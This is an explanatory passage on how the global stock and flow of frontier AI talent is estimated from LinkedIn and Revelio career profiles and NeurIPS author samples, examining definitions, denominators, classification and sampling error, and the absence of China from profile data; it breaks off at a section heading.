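# Measuring the Stock and Flow of Frontier AI Talent

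## What counts as frontier AI talent, and how a count can go wrong

Frontier AI talent is the group of people able to help build or advance the most capable AI systems. Governments cite estimates of its size when they set visa rules and research budgets, and forecasters use them to judge which countries could build such systems. No register of these people exists, so anyone counting them has to rely on an observable proxy for that ability, such as a job title, a conference paper or a post at a particular laboratory. The choice of proxy affects the total more than anything else.

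Published totals differ enormously. *Talent in, Talent out* (Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni, 2026), a data brief from the Berlin think tank interface, uses online career profiles to put the global AI workforce at about 1.6 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States alone, whom a data company identified by their papers, datasets and models. VentureBeat (2019) reported that 22,400 people wrote papers for the top AI conferences in 2018, and a single large conference has thousands of authors. Individual laboratories are smaller still. According to *2017全球人工智能人才白皮书* (Tencent Research Institute, 2017), a white paper on global AI talent, Facebook's main AI research group had 82 staff and Tencent's own AI Lab had 380. The leading laboratories have grown greatly since then, but their technical staff remain a tiny fraction of 1.6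 million.

### Layers that nest and layers that overlap

Averaging these figures would make no sense because they describe different groups of people, some nested within others and some only overlapping.

Counts of AI talent in Germany vary widely with the definition. Pal and colleagues sort career profiles there into three tiers: nearly 25,000 people in non-technical or unrelated jobs who know something about AI (Tier 0), more than 75,000 software and data professionals who may use basic machine learning (Tier 1), and just over 17,000 researchers and engineers who work directly with deep learning, the many-layered neural networks behind current AI systems (Tier 2). Stanford HAI's index counts 48,520 German authors and inventors. Its editors describe this group as a narrower slice than labour-market data, and it is smaller than the three tiers' total of about 117,000, but it is nearly three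 times the size of Tier 2. Even if everyone in Tier 2 had published or patented something, more than 30,000 authors and inventors would fall outside that tier. Many of them probably work in other fields, since healthcare and bioinformatics is among the most common specialisms in the index. A hospital physicist who publishes a tumour-detection model is an AI author whatever her career profile lists, while an engineer who keeps a large training run going at a company may never publish.

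Frontier AI talent lies mostly within Tier 2 and is far smaller. The tier takes in anyone whose job involves developing, applying or researching deep learning, which would include a technician who adapts a camera system for a bottling plant. The employers who build the leading systems are few. Stanford HAI attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry alone, and 42 to OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. (A notable model is one that the research group Epoch AI lists as significant for its performance, influence or historical importance.)

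The definition is based on ability, so counting only the staff of those companies would miss some people who could do this work but lack access to the computers it needs or prefer a university. A staff list shows who builds frontier systems now. People just outside the laboratories also matter for forecasting where such systems could appear next, and they are much harder to identify.

### The headcounts of 2017 and 2018

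Two early estimates of the world's AI talent show how much the total depends on who is counted. In late 2017 Tencent Research Institute and the recruitment site BOSS Zhipin put the total at about 300,000. About 200,000 of them worked in industry, and the other 100,000 were at 367 universities, including more than 6,000 scholars and more than 70,000 graduate students. A couple of months later Element AI, a Montreal start-up, published a figure of 22,064 researchers with doctorates, according to BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration*.

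The first number is nearly fourteen times the second, mostly because the definitions differ. Tencent's total includes students. For start-ups, the institute counted all employees, including those who don't work on AI, which gave 78,700 people at 1,078 American firms and 39,200 at 592 Chinese ones. The institute acknowledged that its databases were not censuses, and it filled missing values with averages of neighbouring entries. The top of its pyramid was fewer than 1,000 people able to lead the field. The leading figures it profiled included 24 investors, whom few definitions of frontier talent would include.

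Element AI searched LinkedIn for people with a doctorate, a mention of technical terms such as deep learning, and skill in programming tools such as Python or TensorFlow. Reports disagree about a further filter on the date of the doctorate. According to IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* (2018), a Bloomberg story, it had to date from 2015 or later. BetaKit says it had to date from 2015 or earlier, to allow for some years of work experience. Bloomberg's version fits the totals better. Dropping the date rule raised the count from 22,000 to as many as 90,000. If BetaKit were right, the 68,000 added people would all have earned their doctorates in the couple of years after 2015, which is hardly plausible because Tencent's figure for all new master's and doctoral graduates in AI was about 20,000 a year.

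Element AI's own estimates differed from each other as much as the two organisations' estimates did. In 2017 it estimated that there were fewer than 10,000 people, based on a search of those active at academic AI conferences. Its 2018 report gave a figure of 22,064, an upper figure of 90,000, and a count of 6,138 from a stricter search. IndustryWeek pointed out that the company sold AI services to firms that could not hire their own experts, so it stood to gain if talent looked rare. Its chief executive, Jean-François Gagné, answered that the aim was to get governments and universities to train more people.

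The highest estimate came from Diffbot, a company that builds databases by crawling the web, which counted more than 700,000 people skilled in machine learning. In Xconomy's *Diffbot’s A.I. Engine Draws Global Map of Machine Learning Expertise*, the company attributed its higher total to searching more widely and in more languages. Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold (2019) compared the three estimates in *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They concluded that no single number could be correct, because the researchers wanted to count very different groups of people, and added that there were measurement problems as well as problems of definition.

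Comparing two countries helps to separate differences in definition from gaps in coverage. FactorDaily (2018) reported Element AI's count as 413 for China and 9,010 for the United States. Tencent's start-up headcount is about nine times Element AI's figure for the United States and about 95 times its figure for China. If the two organisations differed only in whom they meant to count, these ratios should be similar. Chinese start-ups may have employed fewer people with doctorates, which would explain part of the difference but could not plausibly explain a factor of eleven. Zwetsloot and colleagues give the obvious reason, that LinkedIn has few users in China.

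### Stock and flow

All the figures so far are stocks, the number of people in a place at one moment. A flow is the number who enter or leave over a period. In MacroPolo's *The Talent*, a study of Chinese AI researchers, the analysts fault most maps of AI talent for showing only a single moment. Stock and flow are tied together by simple accounting:

next year's stock = this year's stock + people newly trained + arrivals − departures − people who leave the field

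Net flow is arrivals minus departures, and it is the figure headlines usually report. Suppose two countries each start the year with 10,000 researchers, train 600 new ones, and lose 200 to other occupations. In the first, 1,500 researchers arrive from abroad and 1,480 leave the country. In the second, 30 arrive and 10 leave. Both have a net flow of +20 and end the year with 10,420 researchers.

But the first country has exchanged about 15% of its researchers, and the arrivals may be more or less able than the people who left. It is also exposed to any change in visa rules. If arrivals halve in both countries, the first has a net flow of −730 and its stock falls to 9,670, while the second's figures barely change. Stanford HAI gives Germany's net flow of authors and inventors in 2025 as −2.4, a twelve-month rolling average, on a stock of 48,520. That figure could result whether almost nobody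 moved or hundreds moved each way.

The identity can also be used to check published stocks. Element AI (2019) put the number of AI specialists at 36,524, up 66% from 22,064 the year before. Migration cancels out for the world as a whole, so the increase of 14,460 should equal the number of people newly trained minus the number who left the field. If the company still required a doctorate, one year's new graduates are unlikely to have supplied that many. Some of the added people may have been physicists and statisticians who moved into AI. Others had probably worked in the field all along and had only recently put it on their profiles. Over roughly the same period, Element AI's count of authors at the top conferences rose by 19%, which may be closer to the field's real growth, though it measures a different group.

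### Whose talent is it?

A country's talent can mean the people who were born there, trained there, live there, or work for an employer headquartered there. Suppose Asha was born in Nepal, took her first degree in Melbourne and her doctorate in Toronto, and now lives in Zurich and works for a laboratory headquartered in California. She is Nepali talent by birth, Australian or Canadian by training (depending on which degree the analyst uses), Swiss by residence, and American by employer. Four reports could each count her under a different country without error, and a fifth that added their totals would count her four times.

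The meanings also give different counts when she moves. If she transfers to the same company's London office, a count by residence moves her from Switzerland to Britain, while a count by employer doesn't change. If she stays in Zurich and joins a Swiss start-up, only the count by employer changes. Residence is the natural measure for questions about visas, but the employer's headquarters may matter more for questions about which government could compel or restrain a developer.

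Many people working in AI live outside the country where they trained. interface found that 49.8% of the AI talent working in Germany in 2025 had earned their degrees there, while the equivalent share in Switzerland was 35.8%. In the United States, the share with an Indian degree rose from 15.6% to 19.0% in a year. These people count toward India's total instead of the US total if talent is classified by training rather than residence.

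### Kinds of error

Even after an analyst has settled on a group and a meaning of "country", a count can suffer from coverage error, which arises when some of the people sought never appear in the data source. For example, Pal and colleagues leave China out of their main analysis because the career profiles they rely on are scarce there, and Stanford HAI's data on authors and inventors also exclude it. The "global" 1.6 million therefore omits one of the two countries that forecasters most want to compare. A count based on prominent authors will also underrepresent the people who build notable models, because companies have come to dominate the making of those models but contributed only six of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024 in Stanford HAI's tally.

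Classification error occurs when a count wrongly includes or leaves out people who are in the source. Career data are prone to it because two software engineers with the same title may do quite different work. The two kinds of mistake do not cancel when the group being counted is rare, because there are far more people to include wrongly than to miss. Suppose 100 of 1,000 software workers are AI specialists, and a sorting method judges 90% of each group correctly. It finds 90 of the specialists and wrongly includes 90 of the other 900 workers, giving a count of 180, which is 80% too high.

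Asking 100 pupils in a school of 1,000 whether they own a dog will give a slightly different answer from asking another 100. This variation, which comes from who happens to be in the sample, is called sampling error, and it is the only one of these errors with a standard formula. *Technical Tiers* (Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni, 2025) drew 1,000 profiles from each of 31 countries and estimated the share of AI workers in the most specialised category at 27% in South Korea, 23% in Israel and 20% in Japan. The 95% margin on the difference between two such shares is a little under four percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain South Korea's seven-point lead over Japan but could explain Israel's three-point lead over Japan. A bigger sample would narrow the margin, but it would not correct for people who have no profile or for profiles the analyst has misread.

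A reporting lag is the delay before a real event shows up in the data. People who move house may not tell their bank for months, so the bank's count of newcomers to a street is always too low for the latest month and rises later. Patent records have a long lag, and the patent series in Stanford HAI's 2026 report stops at 2024. In a series that runs to the present, the lag produces an apparent fall at the end, even if the true number is steady. One way to check whether a fall is real is to compare the latest year's figure with the one the previous edition gave for its own latest year, when the data were equally fresh.

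Finally, most sources do not record where a person comes from, so analysts use an origin proxy, an observable fact that stands in for it. For AI talent, the usual proxy is the country of the first degree. Pal and colleagues defend it with OECD figures showing that only about 8% of bachelor's students in member countries are foreign. The share is 4% in the United States, but 18% in the United Kingdom and up to 28% in Australia and New Zealand, so the proxy misclassifies many people like Asha as Australian. These percentages cover undergraduates in every subject. Students who later become AI researchers may well be more likely than others to have gone abroad for their first degree, in which case the proxy is less accurate for them than the averages suggest.

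## Counts from LinkedIn and other online career profiles

Most counts that compare many countries start from career profiles, because no other source covers so many workers in the same format. LinkedIn, which has more than 1.3 billion members, supplies AI figures to Stanford HAI for its AI Index and to the OECD. Other companies gather public profiles from across the web, and the think tank interface uses data from one of them, Revelio Labs. All of these counts depend on who keeps a profile, what they put on it and how analysts interpret it.

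### How LinkedIn decides who is AI talent

According to the appendix to Stanford HAI's 2026 index, LinkedIn matches the skills members add to their profiles to a standard list of more than 42,000. It divides the AI skills on that list into AI engineering skills, such as machine learning, that are needed to design, build, deploy and maintain AI systems, and AI literacy skills that are needed to understand and use AI tools. LinkedIn also sorts job titles into more than 16,000 occupations and treats some of them as AI jobs, including machine learning engineer, data scientist and computer vision engineer.

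LinkedIn counts a member as AI talent if they have added at least two AI engineering skills or have ever held an AI job. A country's AI talent concentration is its number of AI talent members divided by its total number of LinkedIn members. Suppose a country has 5 million members, of whom 30,000 list two AI engineering skills and 25,000 have held an AI job, with 15,000 in both groups. Its AI talent is 30,000 + 25,000 − 15,000 = 40,000 people, and the concentration is 0.8%. The figure for the United States is 0.88%.

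The count includes people who have left the field, because a past job is enough to qualify. This makes some sense if talent means ability, since someone who left last year could come back. It makes less sense for someone who was a data scientist for a few months in 2014.

The OECD publishes LinkedIn's figures on its AI policy site, OECD.AI, with a narrower definition. According to its methodological note, *LinkedIn data*, AI talent means members who hold an AI job, so neither a list of skills nor a former job is enough. (For its migration figures, the OECD also includes people with AI engineering skills.) The two rules would treat these four people as follows:

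| Person | Counted if the rule is a current AI job? | Counted if the rule is two skills, or a past or present AI job? |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientist at a supermarket chain who lists no skills | Yes | Yes |
| Former machine learning engineer who now runs a restaurant | No | Yes |
| Sales manager who lists "custom GPTs" and "AI productivity" | No | Yes |
| Engineer at a frontier laboratory whose title is "member of technical staff" and who lists no skills | Probably not | Probably not |

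LinkedIn classes custom GPTs and AI productivity as AI engineering skills, and they are among the fastest-growing skills in that group. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up with written instructions, usually without programming, so a sales manager could plausibly list it as a skill. OpenAI and Anthropic give many of the people who build their models the title "member of technical staff", so an engineer's title may not show that they work on AI. The broader rule therefore includes people who are far from the frontier and can still miss some who work at it.

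Even LinkedIn's classification of AI jobs depends on the skills people list. According to *Where is Europe's AI workforce coming from?* (Hemmen and Pal, 2024), an earlier interface brief, LinkedIn classifies an occupation based on the share of AI skills among its 50 most characteristic skills. Skills that appear everywhere, such as Microsoft Word, get less weight when LinkedIn selects the 50. If enough actuaries began to list AI skills, LinkedIn could reclassify actuary as an AI job, and every actuary would then count as AI talent, including those who had never listed an AI skill.

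### When the count rises and nobody has changed jobs

LinkedIn's figures can therefore grow without any change in the work people do. Suppose the country with 5 million members and 40,000 AI talent also has 200,000 software developers who list one AI skill and so are not yet counted. Recruiters start to search for AI skills, and 2% of these developers respond by adding a second one to their profiles. That adds 4,000 people to the count and raises the concentration from 0.8% to 0.88%. The change could accurately be reported as 10% growth in AI talent in a year, although nobody was hired, trained or moved.

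It is unclear how much of the growth comes from the fashion for listing AI skills, but that fashion is strong. Pal and colleagues report that the number of LinkedIn members adding AI skills in the United Arab Emirates rose 80-fold between 2016 and 2025. The country's AI talent concentration slightly more than doubled between 2019 and 2025. The periods differ, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but training or immigration could not plausibly produce an 80-fold rise. Requiring at least two AI skills presumably filters out many people who add a single fashionable term, but not those who add several.

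Changes in LinkedIn's definition of AI talent can also move the series. The OECD warns against comparing migration figures from before and after 2019, when LinkedIn began to count people with AI job titles as well as those with AI skills. In 2023 LinkedIn split AI skills into engineering and literacy, and the migration figures now use only the engineering group. The skills in each group change too. In the May 2024 data that Hemmen and Pal used, the top AI skills included data structures, a standard topic in early computer science courses, and Pandas, a tool for handling tables of data. A second-year student who listed both would have counted as AI talent. Neither skill is among the leading AI engineering skills named in *LinkedIn data*. If LinkedIn has dropped them, many students and analysts would no longer count as AI talent, even though their skills had not changed.

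The published shares of women suggest how much changes in LinkedIn's method can affect its estimates. *LinkedIn data* puts women at 24.9% of AI talent with engineering skills worldwide in 2016 and 26.7% in 2023, a rise of under two points in seven years. Stanford HAI's 2026 index gives 30.5% for what appears to be the same quantity, nearly four points more after about two years. Yet the index also describes the gender ratios in most countries as roughly flat since 2016. Both can be true if LinkedIn changed its definition or its set of countries and then recalculated the earlier years, which would have moved its estimate of the 2016 share by several points.

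Anyone comparing two editions therefore needs to know whether the older one used the same rule. The Jerusalem Post reported a 2024 concentration of 1.98% for Israel and 1.64% for Singapore, and wrote that LinkedIn counted literacy skills such as ChatGPT. The 2025 figures, 2.1% and 1.8%, count only engineering skills. If the newspaper described the rule correctly, both concentrations rose despite a stricter definition, and the true increase was larger than the difference between the figures. If it confused the two groups of skills, the figures may be comparable. The safest way to get a trend is to take every year from one edition, because LinkedIn can apply its current definition to old profiles.

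Stanford HAI's chart shows growth in AI talent concentration between 2019 and 2025 for only the 15 fastest-growing countries. Turkey was the slowest of these at 75%, so growth in the other countries in the sample must have been 75% or lower. The chart therefore doesn't support the claim in the accompanying text that concentration rose by at least 75% in every country in the sample.

### What the denominator does

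Israel had the highest concentration of AI talent in 2025, at 2.1%, followed by Singapore at 1.8% and Luxembourg at 1.6%. Germany had 1.15% and India 1.01%. The United States, at 0.88%, was outside the top 15. The Jerusalem Post described the 2024 figures as shares of each country's workforce, but they are shares of LinkedIn members, a group that leaves out many workers and includes students and retired people.

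To see why this matters, let *s* be the true share of AI specialists among a country's workers, *a* the fraction of those specialists who are on LinkedIn, and *b* the fraction of other workers who are. Leaving students and retired people aside, and assuming LinkedIn classifies everyone correctly:

concentration = *s* × *a* / (*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*)

Suppose 1% of workers in each of two countries are AI specialists, and 90% of these specialists have joined LinkedIn. In the first country, 80% of other workers have also joined, so specialists make up 0.9 / (0.9 + 79.2), or 1.1%, of LinkedIn members. In the second, only 40% of other workers have joined, so the share is 0.9 / (0.9 + 39.6), or 2.2%. The second country appears to have twice the concentration of AI talent because fewer of its other workers use LinkedIn. If 80% of them eventually joined, its measured concentration would fall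 by half even if the number of specialists stayed the same.

As a safeguard, the OECD includes only countries where LinkedIn covers at least 40% of the labour force and there are at least ten AI hires a month. Both countries in the example would meet these thresholds. The OECD makes an exception for India, which falls short of 40%, because of its economic importance, but warns that India's figures may give a less complete picture.

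By LinkedIn's measure, India's concentration of AI talent is about 15% higher than that of the United States. But Pal and colleagues find that the United States has slightly more AI workers in total, and India has roughly four times as many inhabitants, so the United States has more than four times as many AI workers per person. Different definitions may explain some of the gap. Most of it probably arises because LinkedIn's measure mostly leaves out the large part of India's population that works in farming, construction and informal trades and has little use for the site.

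The ranking at the top also depends on the choice of denominator. Calcalist's *Israeli women are nearly three times more represented in AI* reports that a LinkedIn index put Israel first by concentration but fifth relative to the working-age population and sixth relative to the working population. On interface's figures, Singapore has 6.94 AI professionals per 1,000 inhabitants and Israel has 3.10, behind Ireland, Switzerland and Luxembourg. Israel's unusually large share of children lowers its figure per inhabitant but not per LinkedIn member, though this can't account for its more than twofold gap with Singapore.

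None of these denominators suits every purpose. A per-worker measure would help a government judge how specialised its economy is. But whether a country could staff a frontier laboratory depends on how many able people it has, so a small country's high concentration is of little help there. LinkedIn's net migration rates per 10,000 members have the same denominator and the same problem.

### Sorting profiles into tiers with a language model

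The latest interface brief uses a different database, from Revelio Labs, which had records of 616 million people in September 2025. Revelio compiles these from public profiles, job postings and related sources, predicts skills that people have not listed, and gives extra weight to jobs and places with few profiles. Pal and colleagues counted 1.6 million of the 616 million people, or about one in 385, as the AI workforce.

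The filter keeps so few people that even rare mistakes can distort the count. If it wrongly let through just one in a thousand of the other 614 million people, more than 600,000 of the 1.6 million would not belong there. It probably also leaves out people who do belong. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that Revelio's list of skills may not cover specialisms such as AI chip design, so the count may miss people on whom frontier systems depend. The database also changes between editions, from 659 million people in interface's 2025 study to 43 million fewer in the next. The world's workforce did not shrink by that much, so some of the year-on-year changes in the brief may come from the way Revelio collects its records.

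The next step is to sort these workers into the three tiers, with deep learning specialists at the top. For the 2025 study, Pal and colleagues gave the 1,000 profiles they had drawn from each country to Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta. Their instructions, which they had refined with DSPy, a program for testing and improving prompts, told the model to write out its reasons for each profile, covering skills, education and job titles, before assigning a tier. They also classified 100 profiles by hand, and the model's label matched theirs for 80.

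With 80 correct answers out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy runs from about 71% to 87%. Pal and colleagues defend the figure by citing studies in which language models sorted texts by policy topic with 58–83% accuracy, and they add that even human experts find many profiles hard to place. Both points are fair, but the top tier is small, so misclassified profiles could inflate its count, as in the example of counting AI specialists among 1,000 software workers.

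Suppose 10% of profiles belong in the top tier, and the model correctly classifies 80% of these profiles and 80% of the others. It then places 8% + 18% = 26% of profiles in the top tier, and most of those do not belong there.

It is possible to undo this if the error rates are known. Statisticians call the share of true members that a method labels correctly its *sensitivity*, and the share of non-members that it labels correctly its *specificity*. The reported share is then:

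observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.26 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.06 / 0.60, which recovers the 10%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

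The formula cannot be applied to interface's results because the published 80% is an overall accuracy, which combines the errors for all three tiers and is consistent with many pairs of sensitivity and specificity. The table shows how the correction would change the three highest top-tier shares in the 2025 study under three such pairs. Each pair could produce an overall accuracy of 80% if about 15% of the test profiles were truly top tier.

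| Country | Reported share | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 80% | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 90% | Sensitivity 60%, specificity 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 27% | 12% | 24% | 40% |
| Israel | 23% | 5% | 19% | 33% |
| Japan | 20% | 0% | 14% | 27% |

The first pair can't be right, since Japan certainly has some deep learning engineers. As a further check, the 2026 brief puts about 14.5% of Germany's AI workforce in the top tier, while a method with a specificity of 80% would report at least 20% even for a country with no top-tier workers. The specificity for German profiles must therefore be about 85% or higher, so the 26% in the example overstates the problem for interface's own data. Even so, the remaining possibilities leave South Korea's true share anywhere from roughly a fifth to two fifths.

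Pal and colleagues argue that patterns for whole countries are more reliable than the labels of individuals. This is true of random errors that cancel out. It is also a reasonable defence of the ranking, because if the error rates are the same everywhere, the order of the countries does not change and the real gaps between them are larger than the reported ones. In the table, South Korea's reported lead of seven points over Japan becomes 10 to 13 points. The argument fails for the size of the top tier, because the people wrongly placed in it and those wrongly left out do not cancel out, and the imbalance stays proportionally the same however many profiles the model classifies.

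The model's overall error rate may differ between countries, because a software developer is easier to mistake for a deep learning engineer than a marketing manager is. Suppose the model correctly labels 80% of the top tier, but also wrongly promotes 15% of software and data professionals and 2% of non-technical people into it. Two countries each have a true top-tier share of 10%. In the first, software and data professionals make up 80% of all workers and non-technical people 10%, so the reported share is 8 + 12 + 0.2, or about 20%. In the second, those groups make up 40% and 50%, so the reported share is 8 + 6 + 1, or 15%. Language could add another difference if the model reads Korean profiles less accurately than English ones.

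Readers could correct the figures only if interface published a table comparing the tier chosen by hand with the tier chosen by the model for every test profile. They would also need to know how the researchers picked those profiles, because a test set with equal numbers from each tier gives a different overall accuracy from a random one. A random hundred from a country like Germany would contain only about 15 top-tier people. If the model labelled 12 of them correctly, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from about 55% to 93%. A useful test would need several hundred profiles, with enough from the top tier in each of the main countries, and a second person to classify them independently. Without such a test, small differences mean little. In the 2026 brief, Munich has just over 3,000 top-tier professionals and Berlin has 2,850, but a slight change in error rates could reverse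 their order.

### Why China drops out

China is missing from both kinds of count. Stanford HAI's LinkedIn data cover 48 countries and territories, including Hong Kong but not mainland China. Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, closed the Chinese version of the site in 2021 and shut down the jobs app that replaced it in 2023. Chinese professionals tend to use domestic services such as Maimai instead. Revelio's database therefore has the same gap. Pal and colleagues stress that this is a limitation of their data, not a finding about China's workforce. They cite other estimates that cities like Beijing and Shanghai each have more than 500,000 people in technology jobs, a far broader group than AI workers.

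These counts may miss as many people as they include. Pal and colleagues (2025), citing MacroPolo, put nearly half of the world's AI experts in China. But MacroPolo's tracker is built from conference papers and covers a different group from the profile counts, so simply doubling the 1.6 million would be wrong.

Chinese-trained workers do appear in profile data when they live abroad. Between April 2024 and September 2025, their share of the AI workforce fell from 15.3% to 10.8% in Singapore, from 6.2% to 4.5% in France and from 10.6% to 7.7% in the United States. Pal and colleagues interpret this as a sign that China is drawing talent back. But people who return to China largely disappear from the database, so it contains little evidence of whether these workers went there.

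The size of the fall also raises doubts. If the number of other AI workers stayed constant, about a third of the Chinese-trained workers in Singapore and nearly 30% of those in France and the United States would need to have left in 17 months. It would be odd for three such different countries to lose people at almost the same rate. A strong pull from Beijing might explain it, or Revelio may have come to hold fewer profiles of Chinese graduates everywhere, perhaps because it collected fewer of them or matched fewer Chinese universities. Rapid growth in the number of other workers would also lower the shares, without any departures. Counting the Chinese-trained people in each country and following the same profiles over time would help to choose between these explanations.

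Hemmen and Pal raise a related worry that Chinese professionals in France may be less likely than their French colleagues to create a profile. Even where the platforms are popular, countries with strong data protection norms have fewer public profiles, which probably lowers Revelio's raw numbers for parts of Europe. Revelio's weights can correct for this only if an outside source gives the true number of people in an occupation. Such a source rarely exists for AI specialists, because the job categories in official labour surveys are too broad to separate them from other software workers.

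### Checks against official statistics

The lack of official counts also makes the profile data hard to test. The main validation of LinkedIn's figures is *World Bank Group–LinkedIn Data Insights* (2018), and both LinkedIn's appendix and the OECD's note refer readers to it. In that paper, Zhu, Fritzler and Orlowski compared LinkedIn's employment and migration figures with official statistics. The figures matched best for skilled workers in knowledge-intensive industries, such as information technology and finance, and coverage was weaker in poorer countries.

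That is encouraging for AI, which is in the best-covered part of the economy. However, the paper tested broad industries and general migration, where official figures are available for comparison. It also predates the 2019 change to the AI talent measure and the 2023 split of AI skills, so its results don't validate the current definitions. Even if a platform represents software workers well, it can misclassify which of them are AI talent.

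*Migration of Professionals to the U.S.* (State, Rodriguez, Helbing and Zagheni, 2014) analysed millions of LinkedIn career histories. It confirmed that the United States was the leading destination for migrating professionals, but found that its share of them had fallen between 2000 and 2012. The ranking is credible because it agrees with other migration data. The trend is harder to trust because the histories come only from people who later joined LinkedIn. If younger professionals in Asia joined in large numbers, their recent moves within the region would enter the data while comparable moves by an older generation would not. The share going to the United States would appear to fall even if migration patterns had not changed. The same caution applies to interface's recent finding that more AI workers now move from the United States to Europe than the other way.

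Interface generally responds to concerns about coverage by arguing that AI workers are unusually likely to keep profiles, since they have the digital skills and benefit from being visible to employers. This is a good argument for headcounts in countries where LinkedIn is popular. It does not help with concentrations, because a group that joins more readily than everyone else will be overrepresented among members. It also does not apply to China, where AI engineers are as skilled with computers as American ones but barely appear on LinkedIn.

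The argument may be weakest for frontier AI talent, because a researcher whom laboratories already want to hire has little to gain from a detailed profile and may prefer to avoid recruiters. An analyst could test this by searching LinkedIn or Revelio's data for the named contributors to a leading laboratory's technical reports, then recording how many have a profile and how many of those the method counts as AI talent. This would estimate the method's sensitivity for the group that matters most. Neither LinkedIn nor interface has published such an estimate.

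## Counts of authors and attendees at the leading AI conferences

Conference papers help fill the largest gap in the profile data, because researchers in China publish at the same conferences as researchers in the United States. Computer scientists treat these conferences much as other scientists treat journals. Reviewers reject most of the full papers submitted, and the organisers publish the rest with the authors' names and employers. Analysts most often use NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, held every December. Getting a paper into NeurIPS is much harder than adding a skill to a profile, so NeurIPS authors are probably closer to the frontier than most of the 1.6 million people in interface's count.

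### The Global AI Talent Tracker

The best-known count of this kind is the Global AI Talent Tracker, which MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute, released in 2020. According to the article *Mapping AI’s Talent Pipeline*, the analysts randomly sampled people who had papers accepted at NeurIPS 2019. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) puts the sample at 675 people; Sheehan worked on the original tracker. The analysts looked up where each person had earned their first degree, attended graduate school and worked at the time. They used the country of the first degree as a proxy for country of origin.

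MacroPolo, which has since closed, repeated the exercise for NeurIPS 2022 in *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). The Economist's *China's lead in the battle for AI talent* extends the series to NeurIPS 2025, applying MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors.

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% | about 50% |
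| At US institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| At Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |

The Economist also found that authors with a Chinese first degree have become more likely to work or study in China. About a third did so in 2019, 58% in 2022 and 68% in 2025.

A website called MacroPolo Archive, which now describes itself as an independent research platform, presents a 2024 edition of the tracker that uses a different method. It is unclear who runs the site, so its figures cannot safely be used to extend the series.

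Looking people up by hand avoids many of the mistakes a language model makes when it sorts profiles, but some people leave few traces online. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), which covered NeurIPS 2018 and was a forerunner of the tracker, left out some authors at Chinese institutions because the analysts could not find their first degrees. The 2019 sample may have a similar gap. Sheehan and Zhuang report that 59% of the sample worked at US institutions and that 27% of those had Chinese first degrees. Applied to all 675 people, these percentages give about 108 people, but the dataset contains 100, and rounding cannot explain the difference. The percentages may rest on only the roughly 620 people whose histories the analysts could trace. If most of the others worked in China, the 11% share working there is a little too low.

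Counts of researchers at "US institutions" can include people who work abroad. The 2018 study classed institutions by headquarters, so a Chinese researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing counted as affiliated with an American one. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), which presents the first results of the tracker, uses headquarters in its chart of researchers at US institutions but physical location in its chart of where Chinese-trained researchers are. According to MacroPolo's *Regional Dives*, most top-tier researchers in Europe who work outside universities are at American companies, such as Google DeepMind in London. The 59% therefore probably overstates the share of authors who lived in the United States.

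Many of the authors are students. MacroPolo calculated that cancelling the visas of all international students would remove more than 60% of the top-tier AI students in the United States and nearly 20% of the country's whole pool. These figures imply that students made up a little under a third of the pool. Students count in the current stock, but many will have to choose a country again within a few years.

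### How large the sampling error is

For a simple random sample, the 95% margin on a share *p* from *n* people is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.29 and *n* = 675, the margin of error is 3.4 percentage points, so the true share of NeurIPS 2019 authors with a first degree from a Chinese university was probably between 26% and 32%. If the analysts sampled one author in eight, as seems likely from the size of the conference, the margin would shrink to about 3.2 points.

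The margins of error are wider for smaller groups. About 196 of the 675 people had a first degree from China, and 34% of those were in China, with a margin of nearly seven points. In the 2018 study, 78% of Chinese-born researchers who had finished graduate school in the United States worked for US institutions, but this figure came from 14 people, and MacroPolo gave its margin as 22 points. The 2019 tracker reported 88% for a similar measure. With so few people in the earlier study, the ten-point difference is not evidence of a change.

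MacroPolo's summary of its 2022 results gives no sample size, so readers can't calculate the margins of error from it. But even if MacroPolo had sampled only 100 authors that year, the margin of error on the 18-point rise from 29% to 47% would be about ten points, so the rise is almost certainly real.

The results for smaller countries are much less reliable. *Regional Dives* reports that Japan had lost 85% of its top-tier AI talent since 2019, and Singapore 65%. It warns that samples for individual regions can be very small, with fewer than 35 people for the whole Middle East, so an 85% fall could mean going from 13 people to two. The Economist's 2025 count of lead authors, which covers whole conferences rather than a sample, has 157 in Singapore, more than in Canada. Singapore may have recovered in three years, but it is at least as likely that the reported fall was partly due to chance.

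The Economist's sample of almost 4,000 authors is less precise than its size suggests, because the journalists sampled papers and then included every author on each one. Co-authors often come from the same university and country, so additional authors on a paper add little new information. If the 4,000 people were a simple random sample, the margin of error on the 50% with a Chinese first degree would be 1.6 percentage points. If every paper's authors had the same origin, the sample would be equivalent to only 600 independent observations, and the margin would be 4 points. The true margin lies between these limits, so the small rise from 47% to about 50% since 2022 could be due to chance.

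### Falling shares of a growing conference

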